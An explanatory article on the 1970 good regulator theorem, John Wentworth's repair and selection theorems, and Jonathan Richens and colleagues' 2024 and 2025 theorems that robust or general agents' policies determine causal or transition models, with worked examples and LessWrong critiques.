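# Jonathan Richens's world-model theorems, the good regulator theorem and selection theorems

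## The good regulator theorem and Wentworth's selection theorems, 1970 to 2021

The good regulator theorem is a 1970 result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It addresses whether a system that succeeds at its task must contain a model of its world, a question AI researchers have since taken up. If they could show that it must, they could predict something about the inside of a capable AI system from its performance alone.

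Jonathan Richens, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues gave the best-known recent answers. In 2024 they proved that an agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025 they proved that an observer can recover the environment's approximate transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action) from the policy of an agent that can reach enough multi-step goals.

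A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given what it has observed and its goal, if it has one. *Regret* is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best achievable, so an agent with zero regret is optimal. Richens's theorems still hold for agents with some regret, while the older results below cover only optimal agents.

### The 1970 theorem and its proof

By 1970, engineers were building models of systems such as air traffic and the hormone balance of pregnant sheep as a step towards controlling them, but nobody had shown that a model was necessary. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that it was. They also drew the corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to regulate efficiently for its owner's survival.

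Their set-up has a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. At an airport, S would include the positions of aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R would be the events in the control tower, and Z would be whatever then happens, good or bad. S takes one of several states at random. The regulator receives the full state without error and responds with an action. The outcome is a deterministic function of the action and the state, Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator's policy, P(R | S), gives the probability of each action in each state.

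A good regulator, in this sense, makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured predictability with Shannon entropy, H(Z) = Σ P(z) log₂(1/P(z)), which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. Entropy works even where outcomes have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. It does not measure whether the outcome is useful. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Alfred Harwood, 2024) repeats an example from an earlier primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F does very well by this standard. Conant and Ashby also required the regulator to be simple, meaning only that it should not randomise when randomising gains nothing.

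The proof needs the fact that making two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, with their sum fixed, always lowers entropy. If the outcomes have probabilities p ≥ q, and an amount δ of probability moves from the less likely outcome to the more likely one, the rate of change of H(Z) with respect to δ is log₂((q − δ)/(p + δ)), which is negative for every δ above zero.

Suppose a regulator has reached the lowest possible entropy, yet in some state s it sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as likely overall as z₂. If the regulator instead took r₁ in state s wherever it used to take r₂, probability would move from z₂ to z₁, nothing else would change, and entropy would fall. But entropy was already at its minimum, so no such regulator exists. This proves the lemma that under an optimal regulator,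 each state leads to exactly one outcome.

The theorem then follows quickly. In a given state, the regulator may still randomise, but only among actions that produce the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions for each state removes the unnecessary randomness without changing the outcomes. R is then a deterministic function of S, which Conant and Ashby wrote as a mapping h from S to R.

Harwood gives an example with three equally likely states. In s₁, action r₁ gives z₁ and action r₂ gives z₃. One regulator chooses between them at random with equal probability, and in s₂ and s₃ it takes actions that give z₁. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has 1/6, so the outcome entropy is about 0.65 bits. Always taking r₁ in s₁ makes z₁ certain and reduces the entropy to zero. Another regulator randomizes in s₂ instead, choosing with equal probability between r₂ and r₃, which both give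 z₁ there. The entropy is already zero in this case, so only the simplicity requirement rules this regulator out.

All this holds only when the regulator's entropy is exactly the lowest achievable. If the entropy is even slightly higher, the proof does not rule out a regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes.

### When the "model" is a constant

Conant and Ashby called the regulator R a model of the system S because R's actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". The proof allows h to map every state to the same action.

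As an example, suppose a sluice gate stands between a river and a field, and S is the height of the river. When the gate is open, the amount of water on the field depends on S, but when it is shut, the field stays dry at any river height. A regulator that always shuts the gate achieves zero entropy without randomness, so it meets every condition of the theorem. Its "model" of the river is a constant function, so watching the gate would reveal nothing about the river. Harwood makes the same point in general terms and doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model of anything. He considers the theorem a neat result about random variables and entropy.

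In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby looked for a boundary between models and non-models, using examples that ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, but found no boundary. They conceded that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. Yet they claimed in their summary that the best simple regulator is isomorphic with the system it regulates. The sluice gate is a counterexample if "isomorphic" has its ordinary sense of a one-to-one correspondence.

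### The repair of 2021

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, thought the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected both to the empty notion of a model and to a mismatch between the regulator Conant and Ashby described and the one in their proof. They described a regulator with its own source of information but, without comment, proved their theorem for one that receives S directly. "R is a function of S" has almost no content for such a regulator, because it could copy its input to its output and count as a model.

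So he gave the regulator an input X in place of S. If X contains enough to reconstruct S perfectly, the 1970 proof still works, and its result is less trivial. The simplest optimal regulator behaves as though it had worked out S from X and then discarded X.

Usually X contains less than that. For example, the system might be a string of ten bits of which the regulator receives five. For such cases Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility, a numerical score for outcomes averaged over their probabilities. Given an input x, the regulator should take the action r that maximises Σ P(s | x) u(r, s), where u(r, s) is the expected utility of taking r in state s. This sum depends on x only through the *Bayesian posterior* P(S | x), which gives the probabilities of the system's states given x. If two inputs have the same posterior, the same actions are best for both, and a regulator without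 needless variation takes the same action each time, so its action is a function of the posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for entropy, where the best action for one input can depend on what the regulator does for other inputs. Harwood (2025) proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which also lets the outcome depend partly on chance.

Harwood also warns that every theorem so far makes a *behavioural claim*, about what an observer can infer from an agent's inputs and outputs. None makes a *structural claim*, about how the agent works inside, for example that it consults a separate model when it plans. One regulator might compute the posterior by Bayes's rule and then find the best action, while another looks up x in a printed table. If their outputs agree on every input, the theorem holds for both and gives no reason to expect one rather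 than the other.

Wentworth wanted a result about the regulator's internal structure. In the final version of his theorem, the regulator first receives information X and stores something about it in a memory M. It then receives Y and chooses its action using only M and Y. Y also determines which "game" the regulator is in, where a game is a rule that maps actions and system states to utility.

Suppose S is whether it will rain tomorrow, X is today's weather data, and Y is the odds on a bet offered this evening. At some odds, the bet is worth taking exactly when the chance of rain is above 65%. If those are the only odds ever offered, the regulator needs just one bit of memory, to record whether the chance is above 65%. If any odds could be offered, the memory has to hold the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities there are odds at which the bet is worth taking under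 one but not the other. For example, at the 65% odds, the bet is worth taking if the data imply a 70% chance of rain but not if they imply a 60% chance.

Wentworth lists four conditions under which this happens in general:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, by the standard of expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to hold on to some of it until it acts.
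3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as optimal play allows.
4. Later information can select among many games. For any two different posteriors that the first round could produce, there is at least one game in which the best action differs between them.

The proof compares two inputs, x and x′. If they give the same posterior, the best response to every possible game is the same for both. A memory that distinguished them would store useless information, which the penalty on storage rules out. If they give different posteriors, the richness condition ensures that the best actions differ in some game. M is the regulator's only information from the first round, so M must differ as well. Wentworth assumes for convenience that the optimal policy is unique. M therefore takes the same value for two inputs exactly when those inputs give the same posterior. The proof does not determine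 how M encodes the posterior, and the encoding need not look like a list of probabilities.

The result depends on each condition. If the regulator did not have to limit its storage, it could keep a raw copy of X without summarising it. If it faced only one game, it might need only a single bit of memory or, as with the sluice gate, none.

This repair, which readers usually call the gooder regulator theorem, is a large improvement on the original. It still doesn't show that success requires an internal model, because Wentworth assumed the two-stage memory instead of deriving it from good performance. He put M into the diagram by hand and then proved what an economical regulator would store there. Later in 2021, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, he called the bottleneck "somewhat-artificial" and noted that the theorem leaves out the process that selects the regulator. The theorem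 also doesn't constrain how the regulator gets from M and Y to an action, so the regulator could look up the action in a giant table indexed by the two.

What M holds also differs from what many people mean by a world model. M holds a posterior over S, the state the system is in. This posterior covers how the system *behaves*, the subject of Richens's theorems, only if we count the system's unknown laws as part of its state.

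### The thermostat dispute

Harwood had used a thermostat as his standard example of the 1970 set-up, with S as the random fluctuations in outside temperature. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that ordinary room thermostats have no outside sensor. They measure the room's temperature, Z, and turn the heat on or off in response. Since no causal arrow runs from S to R, the theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat, and Kennaway held that it doesn't apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls.

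Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop in time by drawing one copy of the diagram for each moment. The circle then becomes a chain, with a row of successive room temperatures and a row of successive controller states. Kennaway objected that time is continuous for a thermostat, and that even in the unrolled chain the regulator's input is the previous outcome, never the disturbance. He also denied that more demanding control requires prediction. Precision temperature controllers typically set their output from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and they sense only the temperature.

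Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of regulator and thought it inferior. They called it "error-controlled" because it acts only once the error has begun, and argued that some variation in the outcome must remain. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. They said the rest of the paper would be about regulators that, like the cow's skin, draw on the cause of the disturbance, but after the proof they added that the theorem applies equally well to both arrangements.

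Unrolling does seem to bring the thermostat within the scope of the mathematics, at least in Harwood's 2025 version, which allows the regulator an incomplete view. If we treat the latest reading as X and consider one step at a time, a good thermostat's next action is a deterministic function of that reading. That is true of a metal strip that bends as it warms, but it gives no reason to think that the strip models the weather. Harwood's formal point can therefore stand, but Kennaway's is the one that matters here, that a device can hold a variable steady without any representation of what disturbs it. Only the person who builds the thermostat needs to know that heat should come on when the room is cold.

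Two things limit how far this counts against the later theorems. First, Conant and Ashby's result is about optimal regulators, and simple feedback controllers often work well without being optimal. Second, a thermostat has one fixed job, whereas Wentworth's argument relies on the variety of games that might come up. When a commenter on Harwood's 2025 post asked for a practical example, Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model and that he was interested in the theory of agents.

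### Selection theorems

By September 2021 Wentworth saw the good regulator theorem as one of a family of results called *selection theorems*. A selection theorem has the form "agents selected under criterion X have property Y". *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) describes such a theorem as being about which "type signatures" of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or competition for profit.

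Wentworth borrowed the term "type signature" from programming for the answers to three questions about an agent. What are its high-level parts, and what data structures represent them? What passes between those parts, and between them and the environment? How does this abstract description relate to the physical or low-level system that implements the agent? For world models, this means asking whether the agent has one, whether it is a probability distribution, and which things in the world its variables correspond to.

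A selection theorem need not mention selection. The coherence theorems of decision theory, for instance, concern an agent that faces bets. If no other strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some, the agent's choices are equivalent to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. To make a prediction about real agents, one must add the premise that selection weeds out strategies that waste resources. The equivalence is again only behavioural, so it does not show how the agent works internally. Wentworth also thought that the theorems' assumptions fit real agents badly, especially humans.

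Wentworth wanted such theorems chiefly to help explain human values. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how they would help to solve alignment, Wentworth answered that the main obstacle to outer alignment (specifying the right objective for an AI) was that nobody knew what kind of thing human values are. Humans are products of selection, so theorems about selected agents could supply better assumptions than the usual utility function. He also hoped the theorems would help with inner alignment, the problem of a trained system that ends up with goals of its own. Researchers did not know what to look for inside the network, and a selection theorem might describe it.

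In the follow-up post on the theorems he hoped for, Wentworth wrote that he was most interested in the internal structure of evolved agents, in particular whether they have separate modules for world model, goals and search. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had already asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth guessed that it does for large evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments. He expected theorems showing that such agents reason in terms of "natural abstractions", high-level summaries of the information about a part of the world that matters far away from it, and that their goals also refer to these abstractions. He cited simulations in which modular variation in the goals produced modular systems, but he knew of no general theorem that explained this result.

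He also doubted that optimality was the right premise. He expected the most important results to come from optima that are *broad*, so that small changes to the agent's parameters reduce performance only slightly, and *robust*, so that the same holds for small changes to the environment. Selection works by local steps and from finite samples, so it should tend to find such optima.

A reviewer of the September post, writing as DragonGod, liked the generality of selection theorems and compared them to the proof that no comparison-based sorting method can beat a certain speed, whatever machine runs it. But DragonGod doubted that "agent" was the right category, because the base versions of large language models are powerful and do not fit it well. About two years after the post appeared, Thomas Kwa commented there that he had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether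 the problem was too hard for the field at the time.

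## The causal theorem of 2024 and its reading as a selection theorem

Richens's 2024 theorem is the kind of result Wentworth had hoped for, though it came from the study of causal inference. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent beyond a certain level of robustness to changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what, because an observer could work out the environment's causal structure from the agent's choices. Before this, it had seemed possible that an agent could adapt without such knowledge, since deep learning systems were already adapting to many new tasks without any explicit causal reasoning.

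### Networks, interventions and the policy oracle

The environment in the paper is a *causal Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. The probability of a whole state of the world is the product of the matching table entries, P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of Vᵢ. The network is causal if it also gives the right probabilities after an intervention, which forces a variable to a value. That variable's table then drops out of the product, and the other tables stay the same.

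Observation alone is often not enough to determine which way the arrows run. If a disease and a fever tend to occur together, the same probabilities fit a network in which the disease causes the fever and one in which the fever causes the disease. The two networks imply different effects on the disease when a drug brings the fever down.

Richens and Everitt add a decision node D and a utility node U. D has no table, because the agent's policy determines the decision, and the arrows into D come from the variables the agent can observe. U is a numerical score that depends on the decision and on some of the other variables.

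They then let the environment change through *local interventions*, which alter one variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a constant or swapping true and false. More general changes would presuppose the graph. For example, Y cannot be made to depend on X if X already depends on Y, because that would create a loop. They also allow mixtures, in which the local intervention is chosen at random. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables by forcing the whole environment into one state or another with suitable probabilities.

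The paper idealises the agent as a *policy oracle*, which takes a description of an intervention and returns the policy the agent would follow in the changed environment. The policy's regret must stay below some bound δ for every intervention in the set. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must judge the patients' risks well without being able to experiment on the ward.

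Two assumptions restrict the task. First, the decision can affect utility only directly, not by changing something else in the environment that affects utility. This holds for labelling images but not for steering a robot. Second, the best policy must depend on the probabilities of the environment's states, which implies that no single action is best in every state. The sluice gate fails this second condition, so the theorem excludes the case that made the 1970 result trivial.

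### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 is about an oracle with zero regret. For almost all environments that satisfy the two assumptions, the oracle's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the joint probabilities of all variables upstream of utility. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. These exceptions depend on a coincidence. For example, one variable might affect the spread of another but not its average, in a task where only the average matters.

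Theorem 2 allows regret up to δ. For small δ, the observer can recover each conditional probability with an error that grows in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse of Theorem 2. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can compute low-regret policies for any utility function over the same variables. Researchers already knew the exact version. Together, the two theorems make having such a model and having low-regret policies equivalent, at least in terms of information. If an agent is robust in pursuing one goal, its policy therefore contains enough information to pursue any other goal in the same environment.

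### Reading the weather from an umbrella

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose it rains with probability p, which the observer does not know, and the agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the sky. It scores 1 for carrying the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so carrying it gives the higher expected score exactly when p is greater than 1/2.

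The observer now announces a lottery that leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces it to be dry, so the chance of rain becomes qp. An optimal agent leaves the umbrella at home while qp is below one half and carries it once qp is above one half, so it switches at q = 1/(2p). If the observer finds the switch at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If p is below one half, the agent never switches, and the observer has to mix in forced rain instead.

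In general, let a be the best action in the forced state and b the action that replaces it at the switch. Let Δ₀ be a's advantage over b in the forced state, and Q its expected advantage over b under the intervention the observer wants to learn about. The agent switches from a to b at q = 1/(1 − Q/Δ₀). In the umbrella example, Δ₀ is 1 and Q is (1 − p) − p, or −0.6, so the switch is again at q = 0.625. Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch by drawing many values of q at random and calculating the fraction for which the agent chooses a.

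The calculation works only if the observer knows Δ₀, so the paper assumes that the utility function and the list of variables in the environment are known. Suppose that getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Carrying the umbrella is then better once the chance of rain exceeds one quarter, and a switch at 0.625 means that p is 0.4. An observer who was wrong about the agent's goal would therefore infer the wrong probability of rain. So the theorem does not provide a way to infer the beliefs of an AI system whose goals are in doubt.

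### From cause to cause

The same procedure can show that air pressure, which is either low or high, affects the chance of rain. When the observer forces the pressure low and repeats the procedure, the switch reveals a 0.95 chance of rain. When the observer forces it high, the chance is 0.35. These chances differ, so pressure is a cause of rain. Forcing a barometer's needle would not change the chance of rain, however well the needle predicts rain when nobody touches it, so the method separates causes from correlations.

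The remaining unknown is x, the probability of low pressure. The observer already knows that the chance of rain without intervention is 0.8, so 0.95x + 0.35(1 − x) = 0.8, and x = 0.75. The same step works for whatever causes the pressure, and for each variable further up the chain. At each stage the observer holds everything off the path fixed and already knows all the links between the new variable and utility, so there is only one unknown. If a variable has many values, the observer uses an intervention that keeps one value and changes the rest to a second, then repeats this for other pairs.

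Some variables affect utility only by informing the agent's decision. A barometer, for example, doesn't cause rain, but an agent that reads it can use the reading to decide what to do. The observer learns about such a variable by hiding all the agent's other inputs and applying a similar argument.

The result also limits what training can achieve. If the training data do not determine whether the disease causes the fever or the reverse, no method can reliably produce an agent that copes with every intervention on the two. Anyone could infer the direction of causation from such an agent's behaviour, so the agent would have to contain information that the data do not.

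If an agent has some regret, an observer can estimate p only approximately. Near the switch the two actions are almost equally good, so a mistake there adds little regret. An umbrella agent with regret of at most 0.1 may switch anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, which puts the observer's estimate of p between about 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves the range of estimates, to between 0.76 and 0.84, in line with the linear error of Theorem 2.

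An error that grows linearly can still be large. To find x, the observer in effect divides by 0.95 − 0.35. If pressure hardly affected the rain, the divisor would be close to zero, and a slight error about rain would become a large error about pressure. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even agents with fairly high regret revealed the causal structure much better than guessing would. The environments' causal networks were very small, so the test does not show how errors build up along a long chain.

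### Reception on LessWrong

Richens and Everitt described their result as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem" and cited Wentworth on how trivial the original can be. Before the paper's conference presentation, a LessWrong commenter who had not yet read it judged its assumptions "far weaker and more realistic" than Conant and Ashby's. This is partly right, since the theorem drops the simplicity requirement and allows some regret, but it also requires good performance under every mixture of interventions, which Conant and Ashby did not require of a regulator.

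In June 2024 the LessWrong user Dalcy posted an enthusiastic note that called the theorems "bona fide selection theorems" and likened them to a causal good regulator theorem. A commenter also recommended the paper under a post about agent structure by Alex Altair, who runs a fellowship in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents). The reply was that the paper's formalism had so far been impenetrable and that the theorem seemed to have "some fairly limiting assumptions".

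Dalcy then worked through the paper in detail as part of Altair's fellowship. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, which Dalcy posted around the end of 2024, credits the paper with four advances. The paper formalises the usual argument for expecting world models, that an agent which keeps utility high despite disturbances must know what affects utility and what affects those things in turn. It also brings in causal information, gives an explicit algorithm for recovering the model, and extends to agents that are only approximately optimal.

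Dalcy's second post, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, qualifies the last of these. Unless Dalcy had misread the proof, Theorem 2 relies on three conditions that the paper does not state:

- The agent almost never randomises, even when it is not optimal.
- Its regret is small for each observation it might make. A small average could hide a terrible choice after a rare observation.
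- Its switching points are slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones. A regret bound by itself would let the agent flip back and forth wherever two actions are nearly equal in value.

In the umbrella case, the flipping does little harm because it can only happen between 0.5625 and 0.6875. With many actions and observations, it is less obvious that the proof works without these conditions.

### Agents that have to notice the change

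Dalcy's first objection was that a policy oracle is a poor model of an agent. Real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, while the oracle receives a description of each intervention from outside it. One of the paper's two authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unknown change from the senses alone is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so any agent that can adapt from its senses alone must also have learned a causal model. A footnote in the paper gives the same argument. An agent that does well without the description would do equally well with it, because the agent could ignore the description.

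The inference is valid, but it is hard to see which agents satisfy its premise. The umbrella agent has no senses, so without the announcement it would have to act the same way at every q and would be badly wrong on one side of the switch. A window would help only until the observer covered it, and the proof does hide the agent's inputs. (Dalcy also doubted the paper's claim that hiding inputs is a local intervention, since fixing an input to a constant would disturb everything else that the input affects.) The reply covers agents that can find out from some source what has changed, but it doesn't show that an agent relying only on its senses could do well under all the interventions that the proof uses.

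### Actions that change the environment

The theorem does not allow decisions to affect utility through the environment, which excludes most of what people mean by an agent. Dalcy called this restriction "pretty major". Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, since it mainly simplified the proofs. A commenter on Dalcy's June note proposed dropping it and weakening the conclusion, so that the observer recovers only the variables upstream of utility and not downstream of the decision.

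This seems right when the decision also affects utility directly, because the observer can then hold the variables in between fixed and apply the old argument to causes that reach utility by another route. But a robot's motor commands affect utility only through its surroundings. Holding those surroundings fixed would leave the commands with no effect, so there would be no switch to observe.

Dalcy's summary promised a third post that would relax one of the main assumptions "without much trouble", but the post had not appeared by late October 2025, about ten months after the first two. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) supplied a proof in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They showed that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment, as a factory robot's do. Their algorithm still queries an optimal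 policy oracle, so the objection about announced interventions applies to it too. Richens's 2025 theorem also allows actions to change the environment.

### A recoverable model and a model in use

Dalcy's most serious objection was to the words "world model" in the paper's title. Dalcy considered "an agent has a world model" a claim about the agent's structure, and thought the theorems supported only a claim about its behaviour. They show that an observer with a list of variables and access to the agent's policies can reconstruct a causal graph over those variables.

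Dalcy imagined questioning a person or a language model about health, with the interventions described in text. One questioner might use sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness as the variables, and another might use dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. They would get two different graphs from the same agent. If the agent has a world model of its own, it presumably has its own way of dividing up the world, which does not change with the questioner. Dalcy still thought the method valuable for finding out what causal beliefs an agent's behaviour implies about any variables the questioner chooses.

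Even that use requires that interventions on the chosen variables make sense, but there are many ways to "set" someone's dietary habits. In another LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had co-written a preprint on this problem thought it was a main reason causal networks would probably not provide a good mathematics of agency. Another user replied that every statement about what would happen if things were different has the same problem.

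Dalcy compared the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which lets an observer reconstruct a utility function from the bets of an agent that obeys certain axioms, whether or not the agent stores one. Richens and colleagues discuss similar results in their follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025). One is Leonard Savage's theorem, which lets an observer fit both a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's choices, such that the agent behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility under those beliefs. Those beliefs can be wildly false. The 2024 theorem goes further because the model it recovers has to match the real environment, or the agent would not have done so well in it.

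But even when an observer can recover an accurate model, the agent need not use that model. The umbrella agent could consist of a single rule, to carry the umbrella whenever q is above 0.625. An observer can calculate from this number that it rains 80% of the time, but the agent never represents the chance of rain or computes anything with it. The paper's more careful phrase, that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, fits this case.

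Such shortcuts are plausibly impractical in a rich environment, because a separate rule for every mixture of interventions on hundreds of variables would take far more space than a causal model that the agent could use to work out the right action. But this argument requires that storage is limited or that training favours compact solutions, and the 2024 theorems include neither condition.

In the June note, Dalcy had read the paper as showing that robust agents "must internally represent" something equivalent to a causal model. The note contrasted this with Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, which Dalcy classed as a black-box result about inputs and outputs. By the end of the year Dalcy was making much the same criticism of Richens and Everitt.

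Wentworth claimed more for his own result, writing in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal minimal regulator meeting his condition must construct a model internally. He has a point that Dalcy's label doesn't reflect, since the memory in his theorem is neither an input nor an output, and the theorem determines what information it holds. But he assumed that memory, so his conclusion about internal structure holds only for regulators known to have such a memory. Richens and Everitt assume no internal parts, so their theorem applies to any architecture but cannot locate a model within one.

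Finding out whether a system uses a world model requires examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues did this with a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

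## The 2025 theorem on agents that pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem applies only when someone tells the agent how its environment has changed, and it doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. A year later Richens and Everitt, now with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, avoided both restrictions by keeping the environment fixed and varying the agent's goal. In *General agents contain world models* they proved that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy.

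They presented this as an answer to an old dispute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without an explicit representation of the world. Later "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without building an explicit model, performed a wide range of tasks and made his approach seem feasible.

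The conference proceedings list the paper by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) under its first title, *General agents need world models*. The October 2025 revision changed "need" to "contain", which fits the proof better because the proof concerns the information in a policy and does not establish how the agent arrives at its actions.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. A world model, in this paper, is any estimate of these probabilities with a bounded error. The environment has no built-in reward, because the goals are defined separately.

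The paper's goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The simplest goal specifies some target states, perhaps an action to take in them, and whether this must happen now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in order, and its *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out the steps to repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

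An agent has *failure rate* δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or find an engineer 60% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 45% of the time. So an agent can fail at a hard goal nearly every time and still have a low δ, as long as no other agent could do much better.

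The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- Its probabilities are stationary, meaning that they stay the same over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other. This excludes anything irreversible, such as a robot that can break beyond repair.
- The agent observes the full state.
- The agent's policy is deterministic, so it never chooses at random.

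Nothing in the list concerns how the agent learned or what it is made of. The agent also does not have to satisfy the axioms of rational choice that Savage's theorem requires.

### A bet on ten trials

Suppose that pressing reset on a jammed machine works with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number from the robot's policy. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to press reset on the jammed machine ten times, going back whenever the machine jams again. One alternative requires at most r of the presses to work, and the other requires more than r. Each alternative also requires a different first action.

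The robot's first action is then a bet on the number of successes, and the observer needs to look only at that action. The robot can't improve its odds later, because the goal fixes what it does at the jammed machine and it can choose only how to get back there for the next trial. Every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so it can keep trying until it gets back. The best achievable chance for each alternative is therefore the binomial probability of that many successes in ten independent trials.

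| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Optimal agent's bet | Bets open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r | more than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than r | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most r | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r | at most r |

As the observer raises r, an optimal agent switches its bet at r = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.3. (The printed algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.25, but the proof of the general error bound uses the simple ratio.) The agent would switch at r = 3 only if the true probability were between about 0.26 and 0.36. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

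An agent with a δ of 0.5 may bet on the less likely side as long as that side is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and it could switch back. The proof still works, since the observer only has to find two neighbouring values of r between which the bet changes from "more than" to "at most". This is enough because each bet alone implies that the side the agent chose was not much less likely than the other. The 2024 proof seems to have assumed, without stating it, that the switching points were well behaved, so the 2025 proof improves on it.

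The proof also uses far fewer goals than the theorem's statement covers. The agent needs a low failure rate only on these bets, one for each value of r and each transition, and could fail at every other goal of the same depth. Richens and colleagues call the goals simple, and they are simple to describe in words. But written out in the paper's logic, the ten-trial goal lists all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, and a fifty-trial goal would list more than 10¹⁵. An agent could take in such a goal only through a shorter description.

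### How accurate the model has to be

Let m be the number of trials, p the true probability, and k the value of r at which the bet switches. The agent bet on more than k − 1 successes, and then on at most k. Since neither bet can be much worse than its alternative, the probability of k or more successes and the probability of k or fewer must each be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

This keeps k close to the average number of successes, mp. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, a random count lies t or more standard deviations above its average with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same bound holds below the average. Combining the two facts gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation is √(mp(1 − p)), so k/m is within √(p(1 − p)/(m(1 − δ))) of p.

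Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for pressing the button at the machine and one for the result, and the opening action adds another. A goal with m trials therefore has depth n = 2m + 1. Substituting this gives the bound in the paper's main theorem, where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and an optimal agent, the bound is about 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 101. If δ is 0.5, the bound at depth 101 rises to 0.092. The guarantee at depth 10 is weak, since always guessing one half, without observing the agent, would be off by only 0.2. The bound is also loose for good agents. Ten trials have depth 21, where the bound allows an error of 0.145, but the optimal agent's switch located the probability much more precisely. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks like δ/√n plus a term of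 order 1/n.

The general bound implies that, for any δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the depth grows. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have learned a very accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. An agent with a δ of 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep as an optimal agent does for the same guarantee.

This is true only if δ stays fixed as n grows. For a real agent, δ would probably rise, because mistakes accumulate over a long sequence. The bound depends on n and δ through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ), so if an agent's success relative to the best possible roughly halves each time the goal depth doubles, the bound barely changes.

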